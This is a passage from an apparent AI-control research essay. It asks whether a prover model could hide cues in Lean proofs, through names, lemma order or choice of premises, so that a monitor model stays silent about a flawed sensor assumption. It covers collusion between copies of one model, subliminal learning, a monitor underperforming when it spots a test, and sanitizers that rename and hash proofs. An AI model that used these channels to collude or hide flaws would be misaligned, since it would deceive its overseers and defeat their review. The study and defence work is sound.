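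Choices also depend on one another. If all six local names in the table are in use at once and have to differ, the number of combinations falls from 262,144 to 20,160, which reduces the capacity from 18 bits to 14.3. How the prover divides the argument affects what the helpers state, and therefore which names suit them. An author who shortens one name will probably shorten the next. In Hellendoorn and colleagues' Coq proofs, the average number of bits needed to encode a token fell from 3.52 to 2.28 once the model could also use patterns from earlier in the same file.

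The monitor may also misread the signal. A program that reads text sees every name exactly, but the monitor has to work out which choices carry the signal and what each one stands for. If it misreads a two-way choice 11 percent of the time, whichever option the prover picked, it loses half of the information.

### How little would be enough

Even 11 bits would be more than the prover needs if it only wants the monitor to keep quiet about the sensor assumption. The prover might also need to send this cue only rarely. If one artifact in a thousand contained a cue, the presence or absence of a cue would convey an average of about 0.011 bits per artifact. That one cue could still lead the company to install a dangerous controller, so a low average rate doesn't prove safety.

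A cue is less reliable when few bits are available. Suppose a sanitizer leaves the prover three bits of choice, or eight equally likely versions of a proof, and one version serves as the cue. One ordinary proof in eight will match it by accident. A monitor that kept quiet at every match would miss about one planted error in eight, and the company might notice. With ten bits, accidental matches fall to one in 1,024. Removing most of the choices can therefore help even if a few bits remain, but how much depends on how often the company tests the monitor.

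Large projects are harder for the overseer because their proofs can carry more hidden data. If the battery software needed 500 lemmas and each offered 11 independent bits, the proofs together could hold 5,500 bits, or nearly 700 characters of plain text.

### Hidden data, style and watermarks in program code

In 2004, El-Khalil and Keromytis's *Hydan* hid data in compiled programs by choosing between machine instructions that have the same effect. It could hide about one bit in every 110 bits of code, so a program with 158 kilobytes of code had room for 11,766 hidden bits.

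That rate doesn't account for detection. Compilers often use one instruction almost exclusively among those with the same effect, so a program full of the rarer forms looks suspicious. El-Khalil and Keromytis also estimated how much data could be hidden while keeping the usual instruction frequencies. For programs from the OpenBSD operating system, the capacity fell by a factor of 5,099, to one bit per 66 kilobytes of code. At that rate the 158-kilobyte program could hide about two bits, which would still be enough for a cue. Windows XP programs, which came from different compilers, could hide much more, at one bit per 1.24 kilobytes. In both cases, counting the interchangeable options overstated the usable capacity, by an amount that depended on the compiler.

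The same habits can identify an author. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) describes a system that picked the right programmer out of 8,903 with 92.3 percent accuracy from programming contest entries. Singling out one author from that many takes about 13 bits, so the code must contain a good deal of information that the task did not dictate. Code written by language models can also be identified. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), a classifier distinguished C programs by GPT-4.1 from those by the closely related GPT-4o with up to 97.56 percent accuracy, and chose among several models with up to 95.40 percent accuracy. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) reports consistent differences between four models across four programming languages.

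All these classifiers had training examples. A monitor might have to recognize style without any, and the evidence that it could is weaker. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) asked general language models, with no training for the task, whether two pieces of code had the same author. GPT-4o was right 87.2 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 85.7 percent. One small model scored about 5 percent, mostly because it kept answering that it was unsure. Those models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current monitor could do.

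Attribution shows that style is readable, but a hidden signal also requires the author to vary it on purpose. The monitor can use a habit that never changes to identify who wrote the proof, but can learn nothing else from it. Watermarks are closer to a deliberate signal, because a watermarking program uses a secret key to adjust the probabilities of a language model's tokens so that anyone with the key can later recognize the text as the model's. Since the program makes these adjustments from outside the model, a successful watermark shows that the text can carry a signal, but not whether a model could put one there unaided.

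Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that code is hard to watermark because a model writing it often has almost no choice about the next token. They nevertheless report high detection accuracy with little loss of quality for two methods designed for such text. In theory, according to *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), a watermark can be undetectable without the key and also survive editing only if the output has some entropy. The paper's robustness guarantee therefore covers only outputs with a long enough stretch in which enough of the tokens were hard to predict.

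A detector can make up for a weak watermark by also looking at the model's ordinary style. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) tested this on the 20 percent of its prompts that left the model the least freedom. Accuracy on these rose from 75 percent to over 95 percent when the detector combined the watermark score with a classifier trained to recognize AI-written text. The prompts were not specifically about code. The result suggests that a weak signal is more useful to a reader who already knows how the writer usually writes. A monitor built from the same model as the prover might be such a reader.

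### Style in formal proofs

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to identify which person or model wrote a proof in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. But several studies from 2026 compare AI-written proofs with human ones and find differences in every layer below the surface text.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-generated Lean libraries with Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. The AI-generated libraries had 0.81 to 3.22 inline claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones. An inline claim is an intermediate fact proved inside a longer proof instead of as a separate lemma. In the AI-generated libraries, 14 to 37 percent of declarations were marked private, so no other file could use them, compared with 1 to 4 percent in the human-written libraries.

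AI authorship may not explain all of this. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, so a proof's purpose also affects its structure. But the archive uses private declarations much as the rest of Mathlib does, so purpose is a less likely explanation for that difference. Subject also matters, since inline claims vary by a factor of seventeen across Mathlib's areas.

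The same study roughly measures how much information a Lean proof contains. After compression, the average proof takes up 338 bits in Mathlib and between 654 and 1,176 bits in the AI-generated libraries. These figures are far above the 43 bits in the example, but they include everything needed to prove the theorem, so they don't measure the room for hidden signals. They do suggest that the longer proofs typical of AI systems give a prover more places to hide a signal.

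Differences remain in the proof term even after elaboration has removed the layout and the tactics. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's AI-written projects and compared the mix of logical steps in their terms with Mathlib's. The distance between the two was 5.8 times the distance between random samples of Mathlib and the rest of Mathlib. Part of the gap came from heavier use of automated tactics, which generate long stretches of term. With their output collapsed, the ratio was still between 3.4 and 3.9. Some of the remaining gap may come from subject matter, which Aryal did not control for. OpenAI's proofs also had useless intermediate claims more often. Forty percent were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent of Mathlib's. Nikolaou likewise found that when Lean proofs of different theorems are compared,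 most measures of distance pick up shared style instead of shared ideas.

A prover's entropy depends on how much its proofs vary from one attempt to the next, which a difference between groups doesn't measure. The best available evidence on this variation comes from proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* again, using only Euclid's starting assumptions and the propositions already proved. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in three independent runs. For each proposition, the researchers divided the number of premises two proofs shared by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged about 0.68 between two runs of the model and 0.37 between the model and the traditional human proof.

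The model therefore had a recognizable habit in its choice of premises, but in a typical pair of its proofs, about a third of the premises appeared in only one proof. Other models had different habits. According to an automated classification, GPT-6 Astra took a different route from the human proof for 161 propositions and Claude Fable 5.1 for only 34. An overseer who knows a prover's habits can predict much of what it will cite, so a signal could be hidden only in the choices the overseer can't predict. Li and colleagues did not ask the models to vary their premises deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that variation a model could control.

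## What the prover and the monitor would need to share

A proof with eleven bits of free choice can carry a cue only if the monitor can identify which choices carry it and what they mean. Suppose the battery company's monitor detects that the proof assumes the charge sensor never fails, but leaves this out of its report. The company would receive the same clean report whether the monitor had read a cue, guessed at one, or omitted the problem without needing one.

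### A key, a convention or a motive

The two systems might share a key, meaning information the company lacks that tells the monitor how to read the prover's choices. Hopper and colleagues' scheme uses such a key. The key could come from training, an earlier exchange, or something the two systems have in common.

The prover and the monitor might instead arrive at a convention without any contact. People who can't talk to each other often coordinate by picking the option that stands out, called a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station. Similarly, the prover and the monitor might each expect the other to treat some oddity in a proof as a request for silence.

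The remaining way for the prover and the monitor to collude requires no message between them. If both have the goal of getting the controller installed, the monitor can detect the flaw and leave it out of its report.

A sanitizer can stop the use of a key or a convention. If it replaces the artifact with a text produced afresh from the public problem S, that text carries nothing about the cue M. The monitor's report R then can't depend on the cue either, even given K, everything the two systems share:

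I(M;R|S,K) = 0

It makes no difference whether K is a secret number or a shared sense of what stands out. But a monitor that never reports faulty sensor assumptions also satisfies this equation, because its report doesn't depend on a cue. The sanitizer can't help by deleting the faulty assumption, because the company wants that assumption reviewed.

Removing cues makes deliberate silence riskier. If the company plants errors to test the monitor, the prover could use a cue to show the monitor which flaws are real. Without a cue, the monitor has to judge from the text. Suppose one flaw in ten is planted and the monitor can't tell which. If it stays silent about 20 flaws, the chance that at least one was planted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But honest monitors also miss errors, so the company would need to see the monitor miss many planted errors before it could call the silence deliberate.

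### Two copies of one model

Simmons's prisoners had to agree on a code. If the prover and the monitor are copies of the same language model, they already share its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and can use them as a key without exchanging anything. The monitor can estimate how likely it would have been to write each line of the proof itself, so unlikely choices that look ordinary to an outsider might stand out to it.

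A company that hosts the model itself has the weights, so in principle it has the key. But it would still have to work out how the prover and the monitor use the key. It could ask a third copy of the model to look for signals, but it has no more reason to trust that copy than the other two. If the company rents the model from a developer, it doesn't have the weights.

Copies of the same model would also tend to find the same conventions and share whatever motives they have, so every way the monitor could end up staying silent becomes easier when one model does both jobs. The clearest evidence that shared weights can have this effect comes from training experiments.

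### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune (further train) a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but when they ask for its favorite animal, it sometimes names cats. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's team found the effect reliably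 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in an open Qwen model.

An experiment needs a control to show that the trait comes from the teacher and not from the extra training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) includes one for the skill of counting letters. A student trained on the answers of a teacher skilled at the task improved, although it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6 percent accuracy. A control student trained on the same 11,000 prompts, but with answers from the unmodified model, stayed at that model's 26.6 percent accuracy.

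Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why common weights should matter. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights w, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that says how small changes in the weights affect the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared error on the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

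Δ = η E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] d

where η is the step size and E is the average over the training inputs. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · Δ = η E[|J(x)d|²] ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about, so training the student to imitate lists of numbers can also move it toward the teacher's preference for cats. A student that starts from other weights has a different matrix, so the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation is only a guide, because in many of the experiments the teacher gets its trait from an instruction rather than a change in its weights.

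### How much has to be the same

Experiments with different models mostly, but not entirely, agree with this theory. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in both directions and found no transfer. For example, an OLMo student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats in 1.7 percent of answers, compared with 1.5 percent before training. In *Beyond Owls*, the letter-counting skill did not transfer to a Nemotron model either.

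*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer between model families, using one million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. A Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. A Qwen student trained on the same data named them in 57 to 80 percent. Each setting had only one training run, although runs on a fifth of the data showed the same gap. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose.

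*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) challenges the idea that common starting weights are necessary. It reports transfer between models that differed in their initial weights, size, architecture, and the order and content of their training data. These models had not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, which may partly explain the different result.

Shared weights make transfer much stronger in most tests, but a monitor from another developer might not be immune. Formal proofs are partly rigid, like number lists, and partly free, like prose, so it's hard to say which results would apply to them.

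Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. The effect was strongest when this addition was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent when the test used the same system prompt as training, but was only 12.9 percent when the test's system prompt was empty. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. A July 2026 LessWrong post, cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), disputes this in its title, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*.

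*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight tasks besides the numbers one, but its strength varied greatly. In a summarization task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer of traits 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Details of the weights that carry no meaning therefore seem to matter, as they would if the weights acted as a key. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced the effect to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens, and leaving these out of training mostly removed it. A sanitizer might likewise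 need to change only a few choices, but to find them, the company would have to know which traits to compare.

Subliminal learning does not show that a monitor can read a message. The student changes because researchers train it on thousands of examples, whereas a monitor's weights are normally fixed and it reads only one artifact. The teacher also doesn't choose what to send, and the student picks up a general tendency rather than a cue about a specific flaw.

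If the battery company fine-tuned its monitor on the prover's old proofs to make it a better reviewer, the monitor might pick up the prover's preferences. It could then be inclined not to report problems, and sanitizing later artifacts would not change that. The company would also have to clean the training data or train the monitor on other proofs.

### Can models read each other's hidden messages?

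There is less evidence on deliberate messages. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from 2023 to 2025 in which researchers could teach language models particular hiding schemes through instructions or fine-tuning. Models could also reason in simple codes when told to, but they got worse as the text became longer or more complex. Anwar and colleagues describe these abilities as nascent. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the results are better evidence of what was already possible than of current limits. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) found that collusion through hidden messages can also emerge unintentionally when training rewards the wrong behavior.

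Writing a signal and reading it are separate skills. In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model learned to summarize loan applications differently depending on the applicant's nationality, but neither that model nor an untrained one could work out the nationality from the summary. A prover that can deliberately vary its proofs would still need a monitor that can recognize those variations.

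### Measuring what the intended reader gains

Unlike Hopper and colleagues' warden, the battery company doesn't know what ordinary messages look like. Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing what different readers can do with a text. If the text contains a hidden message, a reader who can decode it should make better decisions than an equally capable reader who can't.

Their setup has a Sender, a Receiver who may know the code, and a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor sets a task with public information X and a correct answer Y. Both readers attempt the task, first without the suspicious text Z and then with it. Let U(Y|X) be the best average score that a given kind of reader can reach without the text, and U(Y|X,Z) the best it can reach with it. The usable information in the text, for that kind of reader, is

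I(Z→Y) = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X)

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

The normalized gap is the gap divided by I_rec. It is one if the text helps only the Receiver and zero if it helps both equally.

Suppose the company privately gives the prover a random yes-or-no fact and asks the monitor and the Sentinel to guess it. Without the proof, each is right half the time. With the proof, the monitor is right 80 percent of the time and the Sentinel 55 percent. The proof raises the monitor's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 5, so the gap is 25 points and the normalized gap is 25/30, or about 0.83.

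Usable information covers only what a particular kind of reader can exploit, unlike the mutual information in the earlier bound. Rewriting a proof can increase usable information by making part of the proof easier to read, so a poorly designed sanitizer could help a weak monitor find a signal.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that reason in writing, with one model acting as both Sender and Receiver. In one experiment, they trained models to use code words while keeping track of coin flips. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel knew none of the code words, 0.29 when it knew half of them, and about zero when it was the same model as the Receiver. The gap narrowed when the Sentinel had more time to think, because it worked out the code words more often.

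In another experiment relevant to copies of the same model, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, then asked various models to recover a secret from the text. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, so they could apparently read more of the cipher. The researchers suggest that models in one family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, but that stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the difference.

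In the loan experiment, the trained model expressed its decision through the tone of the summary, a convention that many models would find. An untrained model could predict the decision from that summary just as well, with about 88 percent accuracy, so the gap was not positive. By this measure, a convention is hidden only if it depends on something that the Sentinel lacks. The company has less to fear from a Schelling point that every capable model would recognize than from one that only copies of the prover would recognize.

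Applying the measure to real proofs would be difficult. The company needs a Sentinel that is both trusted and about as capable as the monitor, but if it had such a system, it could use that as the monitor instead. A weaker Sentinel might miss information that isn't hidden, and the company couldn't tell the resulting gap from one caused by a secret code. The monitor could also do badly on purpose when its input looks like a test. The auditor also has to choose a task that depends on the hidden information. If the monitor learned to ignore a sensor flaw but the task didn't involve that flaw, the gap would be close to zero.

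### A test of rewriting

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether a language model can remove hidden signals by paraphrasing. They built an artificial loan task in which the applicant's nationality determined the correct decision. The applicant's finances alone gave the right answer only about 70 percent of the time. They trained a Qwen model to hide the nationality in a summary and to make the decision from it. Of the six hiding schemes, two used formatting, two used wording and two used meaning, such as which facts the summary emphasized.

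Another copy of the original Qwen model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each scheme, following either a mild or an aggressive instruction. The table gives the trained model's accuracy for each scheme.

| Where the signal was | Before rewriting | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
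| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

Mild rewriting destroyed only one of the six signals. Aggressive rewriting did much more damage to the signals in formatting and wording but barely affected those in meaning. A perfect paraphrase would leave these signals intact because it preserves meaning. In a proof, the closest equivalents to meaning are the choice of lemmas and the route of the argument. A sanitizer that keeps them also keeps any signal they carry, however thoroughly it changes the names and layout.

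Aggressive rewriting also introduced errors. It damaged relevant content in 16 percent of summaries, compared with 3 percent for mild rewriting, according to a language model that compared the texts. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses. With proofs, the kernel can check the rewritten version and reject it if the rewriting broke it. But the kernel can't detect when a paraphraser changes the statement into a different one that the proof also supports, so the company could rewrite proofs much more freely than statements.

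The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers planted the signals through training, and signals that arise on their own might be fainter and easier to destroy. The company could use the same method to test a proof sanitizer by planting known signals in its own proofs, running the sanitizer, and checking whether a reader trained on those signals still had an advantage.

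### Whether they would want to collude

Two systems that could exchange cues might still not collude. Eric Drexler argued in 2022, and repeats in his newsletter essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that people can readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. He thinks collusion is harder the more the systems differ in their abilities, knowledge and roles, especially if some are assigned to find fault with others. He also thinks it is harder when many systems must take part, when a single defector can ruin the plan, and when the systems can communicate only through a few controlled channels.

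Diversity among reviewers makes it less likely that all of them will keep quiet about a flaw. Suppose each of ten reviewers would keep quiet with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, if they decide independently, but 90 percent if they are copies that always decide alike.

Critics reply that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if all of them gained by it. Without exchanging messages, each could predict which of the others would cooperate, and cooperate with those. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. But one prover and one monitor fit his proposal poorly, because there are only two systems, they may be copies, and they work together on one artifact after another. In the company's favor, the monitor can stop the collusion by itself by reporting honestly.

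The company could try to make honest reporting more attractive. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes this for isolated superintelligent systems that check one another's proofs of alignment. A system that reports a hidden message in another's work gains a very large amount of reputation, which it needs to be released. If the others confirm the report, the sender is shut down. Sending a cue is then risky, because the intended reader might prefer the reward.

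Negozio's argument that undetected messages don't matter because "undetected means unreceived" is weaker. In a secure scheme, the receiver can read a message that nobody else can detect. His reward for reporting messages works only if the receiver values it more than what it could gain from collusion. Reports would also be hard to confirm. If the prover and monitor are copies of the same model and their shared weights are the key, the monitor may be unable to explain how it recognized the cue. A dishonest reporter could also invent a code afterwards and "find" almost any message in a proof, because proofs contain so many free choices. The company could guard against this by having the monitor state the code in advance and then checking whether the code predicts anything about later artifacts.

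The protocol also assumes that the systems differ significantly, and Negozio leaves open how to make them differ. He argues that isolated, diverse systems can't coordinate on a falsehood, because there are endless falsehoods and the truth is the only Schelling point. This argument is doubtful for copies of one model, because they might well pick the same falsehood.

Using models from different developers may not provide enough diversity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how often they give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

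κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of zero means that the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of one means that they always agree. If two models agree on 90 percent of questions, and independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 80 percent, κ is 0.5.

The researchers had nine models judge the written answers of many others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation arose because better models resembled the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the same test,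 the Llama model scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A monitor could therefore miss the sensor flaw for the same reason that the prover overlooked it, without any collusion. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so it doesn't show how similar current models' mistakes would be when they review proofs. Before the battery company relies on a monitor from another developer, it could plant errors in several artifacts and check whether the monitor catches those that the prover's own model misses.

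## Renaming the parts and re-elaborating the script

Besides testing its monitor or choosing one from another developer, the battery company can change what the monitor reads. The simplest way is to remove whatever the kernel ignores. The proof about list reversal has room for 43 bits of hidden signal, 30 of them in names, so a sanitizer that only renamed parts would remove most of that room.

### Names by rule

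Here is a short Lean file as a prover might write it:

```lean
-- Adding zero changes nothing.
theorem add_nothing (count : Nat) : count + 0 = count := by
  rfl

theorem swap_sum (left right : Nat) : left + right = right + left := by
  exact Nat.add_comm left right
```

A renaming sanitizer might turn it into this:

```lean
theorem L1 (x0 x1 : Nat) : x0 + x1 = x1 + x0 := by
  exact Nat.add_comm x0 x1

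theorem L2 (x0 : Nat) : x0 + 0 = x0 := by
  rfl
```

The rewrite removes the comment, gives the variables and theorems numbered names, and swaps the order of the two theorems. A program can do all this without understanding the mathematics, but each step must follow a rule whose result the prover can't influence.

Comments and layout are the easiest parts to clean. The sanitizer parses the file into a syntax tree, drops comments and spacing, and prints the tree with its own line breaks.

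Variables take slightly more work. In `fun x => x + 3`, Lean's notation for the function that adds three, x is a bound variable, meaning that the function itself introduces it, so any other name would do. Two expressions are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of bound variables. To make such expressions identical, a program can replace each use of a bound variable with its de Bruijn index, the number of other binders (places that introduce a variable) between the use and the variable's own binder. In `fun x => fun y => x + y * 7`, y becomes 0 and x becomes 1, and the binders no longer need names. O (2025), in *About alpha conversion in Lean 4*, asked why `rfl` can prove that `fun x => x + 3` equals `fun y => y + 3`. The answer was that Lean already represents bound variables by their indices.

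Lemmas need a different method, because other parts of the file refer to them. A sanitizer can identify each lemma by a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the lemma's content. The same content always gives the same hash, and two different contents practically never share one. The programming language Unison identifies all its definitions this way. Unison's *The big idea* gives the example of the function `increment n = n + 1`, which becomes roughly `#arg1 -> #a8s6df921a8 #arg1 1`. Here `#arg1` replaces the name `n`, and a hash of the definition of addition replaces the plus sign. Unison then hashes this expression to get a 512-bit identifier for `increment`. It stores the name `increment` separately and shows it only when someone reads or edits the code.

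Unison's developers wanted to avoid needless rebuilding and conflicts between library versions, but the technique would also suit a sanitizer. *Ix*, a project for producing cryptographic certificates of Lean proofs, applies the technique to Lean. Its compiler translates Lean code into a format that is identical for alpha-equivalent versions, and keeps the names in a separate object so that another program can restore the source. A sanitizer would discard that object. Ix is at an early stage, and its documentation warns against using it for any purpose.

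If a lemma's hash included its proof, as the hash of a Unison function includes its implementation, changing one tactic would change the lemma's name and the name of everything that depends on it. This would add no information, because the proof determines the hash, but it would make a small difference deep inside a proof visible throughout the file, which could raise what Anwar and colleagues call usable information. The sanitizer can avoid this by hashing only the lemma's statement. It can also use the hashes only to sort the lemmas, then name them L1, L2 and so on.

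Sorting the lemmas removes another free choice. A lemma has to come after the lemmas it uses, but lemmas that don't depend on each other can appear in any order. Ten such lemmas have 3,628,800 possible orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits. The order is fixed if the next lemma is always the one with the smallest hash among those whose premises are already in place. Definitions that refer to each other in a circle have no natural starting point, so Unison sorts them by the hashes they would have without the circular references.

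The conditions inside a statement also need sorting, since five independent conditions have 120 possible orders, which can encode about seven bits. Arasu (2025), in *Normalize definitions (for hashing and caching)*, wanted to recognize repeated Lean definitions to avoid repeating language-model work. Another user suggested Lean's built-in hash, which he believed already ignores variable names, and recommended also putting variables and hypotheses into a standard order. Arasu's tool worked well without the standard order, but a sanitizer would need it.

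### How much counts as the same

Arasu's examples include two functions that add the same numbers, one as m + n and the other as n + m. Renaming the variables by position leaves them different, even though they always give the same result. Maziarz, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence*, list four ways in which two pieces of a program can be equivalent:

| Equivalence | What it ignores |
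|---|---|
| Syntactic | Nothing within the syntax tree |
| Alpha | Names of bound variables |
| Graph | Also the order of independent local definitions, and whether an intermediate result has a name of its own |
| Semantic | Everything except the resulting value |

A sanitizer removes more free choices if it uses an equivalence further down the table. Syntactic equivalence is trivial to check, but no program can decide semantic equivalence in every case. Maziarz and colleagues stop at alpha-equivalence because they have compilers in mind, and graph equivalence ignores choices that affect when a program computes a result and how long it keeps it. Those choices matter little in a proof because nobody runs it, so a proof sanitizer could reasonably aim for graph equivalence.

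The rewriter has to recognize when a proof contains the same fragment twice. Otherwise the prover could send a signal by choosing whether to prove a fact once or repeat the argument. De Bruijn indices are not enough for this. Suppose a function with argument `t` contains `fun x => x + t` twice, once directly and once inside another function. The second `t` is one binder further from where it was introduced, so the fragments become `0 + 1` and `0 + 2` and no longer match. Different fragments can also look identical, because variables from different binders can receive the same index.

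Maziarz and colleagues' method describes each fragment by its shape, with a blank for every variable that comes from outside the fragment, and a list of those variables' names and positions. The fragments x + 2 and y + 2 have the same shape but different lists. When the program reaches the binder for x, it moves x's positions from the list into the shape and drops the name, so `fun x => x + 2` and `fun y => y + 2` get the same description.

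The program builds the description of each expression from the descriptions of its parts, so it doesn't reprocess the whole body of a function at every binder, as an earlier method used in Lean did. For an expression of n symbols, the work grows as n(log n)² instead of n². With a million symbols, that is about 2,500 times less work, ignoring constant factors. *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and Geuvers, 2024) reduces the growth further, to n log n, and also takes into account what the outside variables refer to when comparing two fragments. Efficiency matters because automated tactics can produce very large proof terms.

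### Names that have to stay

Some names can't change because something outside the artifact refers to them. These include library names such as `List.reverse` and the names in the company's specification. Comparator, the tool that compares a proof with a trusted copy of its statement, finds theorems by name. If the company lists a theorem called `charge_stays_in_limits`, the prover's file must contain a theorem with that name. If the company leaves a definition for the prover to fill in, the definition's name must match too. None of these names can carry a signal, since the company or the library's authors fixed them before the prover started work.

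The names the prover invents for its own definitions are harder to deal with. The kernel accepts any name, but a name may be the only indication of what a number in the world model stands for. In Commelin's *Content-hashing declarations* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Mario Carneiro gave the example of two types called Meters and Feet, each containing one real number. If their content alone identified them, they would be the same type, and a function that expects meters would accept feet. Commelin replied that mixing them up would not yield a proof of a falsehood, which was his main concern. Carneiro argued that a type includes an interpretation of its values as well as the values themselves.

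Unison has the same difficulty. According to Unison's *Unique types*, the four suits of a deck of cards and the four points of the compass count as one type, because each is a list of four options that carry no other data. A programmer can prevent this by marking a type as unique, which makes Unison add a generated identifier to the type's hash. A sanitizer that used this method would have to generate the identifier itself, since letting the prover supply it would give the prover another free choice in which to hide a signal.

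Commelin's and Carneiro's points both apply to the battery company. Replacing a helper lemma's name with a number doesn't harm the mathematics. But the monitor also has to judge whether the definitions describe a real battery, which is much harder if `chargeSensor` becomes `D7`. A trusted person could read the definitions and give them new names, which is feasible for a few dozen definitions but probably not for thousands.

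### What renaming costs the reader

In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) tested how much language models rely on names, using the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which beginners prove elementary facts about natural numbers. Li used 68 problems from the tutorial, which has 79 levels according to *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025). A program garbled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems by randomly replacing, inserting and deleting characters. It did this to five degrees, from replacing about two percent of characters to replacing all of them. Five models attempted every problem five times at each degree and five times with the original names.

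| Model | Effect on accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Significant loss | 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | Significant loss | 0.024 |
| GPT-5 | No significant loss | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No significant loss | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | No significant loss | 0.308 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if garbling had no effect. Li treats values below 0.05 as significant. The three models that kept their accuracy were the ones Li classes as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5's p-value is close to 0.05, so a larger experiment might have found a small loss of accuracy.

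All five models took longer when the names were garbled, with p-values of 0.0004 or less. The delay is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure how much time renaming would add to a review.

Partly garbled names sometimes did more harm than completely random ones. Li suspects that the leftover pieces of familiar words distracted the models. If so, a sanitizer should replace the whole name instead of changing a few letters.

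The results are encouraging for renaming lemmas. The models are no longer new, and Li's test was harsher than a sanitizer would be, because it garbled even the names of basic operations such as addition. But the models only had to write proofs, which didn't require working out what the garbled terms had originally meant, and none of them attempted it. The monitor does need those meanings, because it must recognize that a definition represents a charge sensor before it can flag the assumption that the sensor never fails. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much renaming the world model would hurt the monitor's performance.

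### Running the script and discarding it

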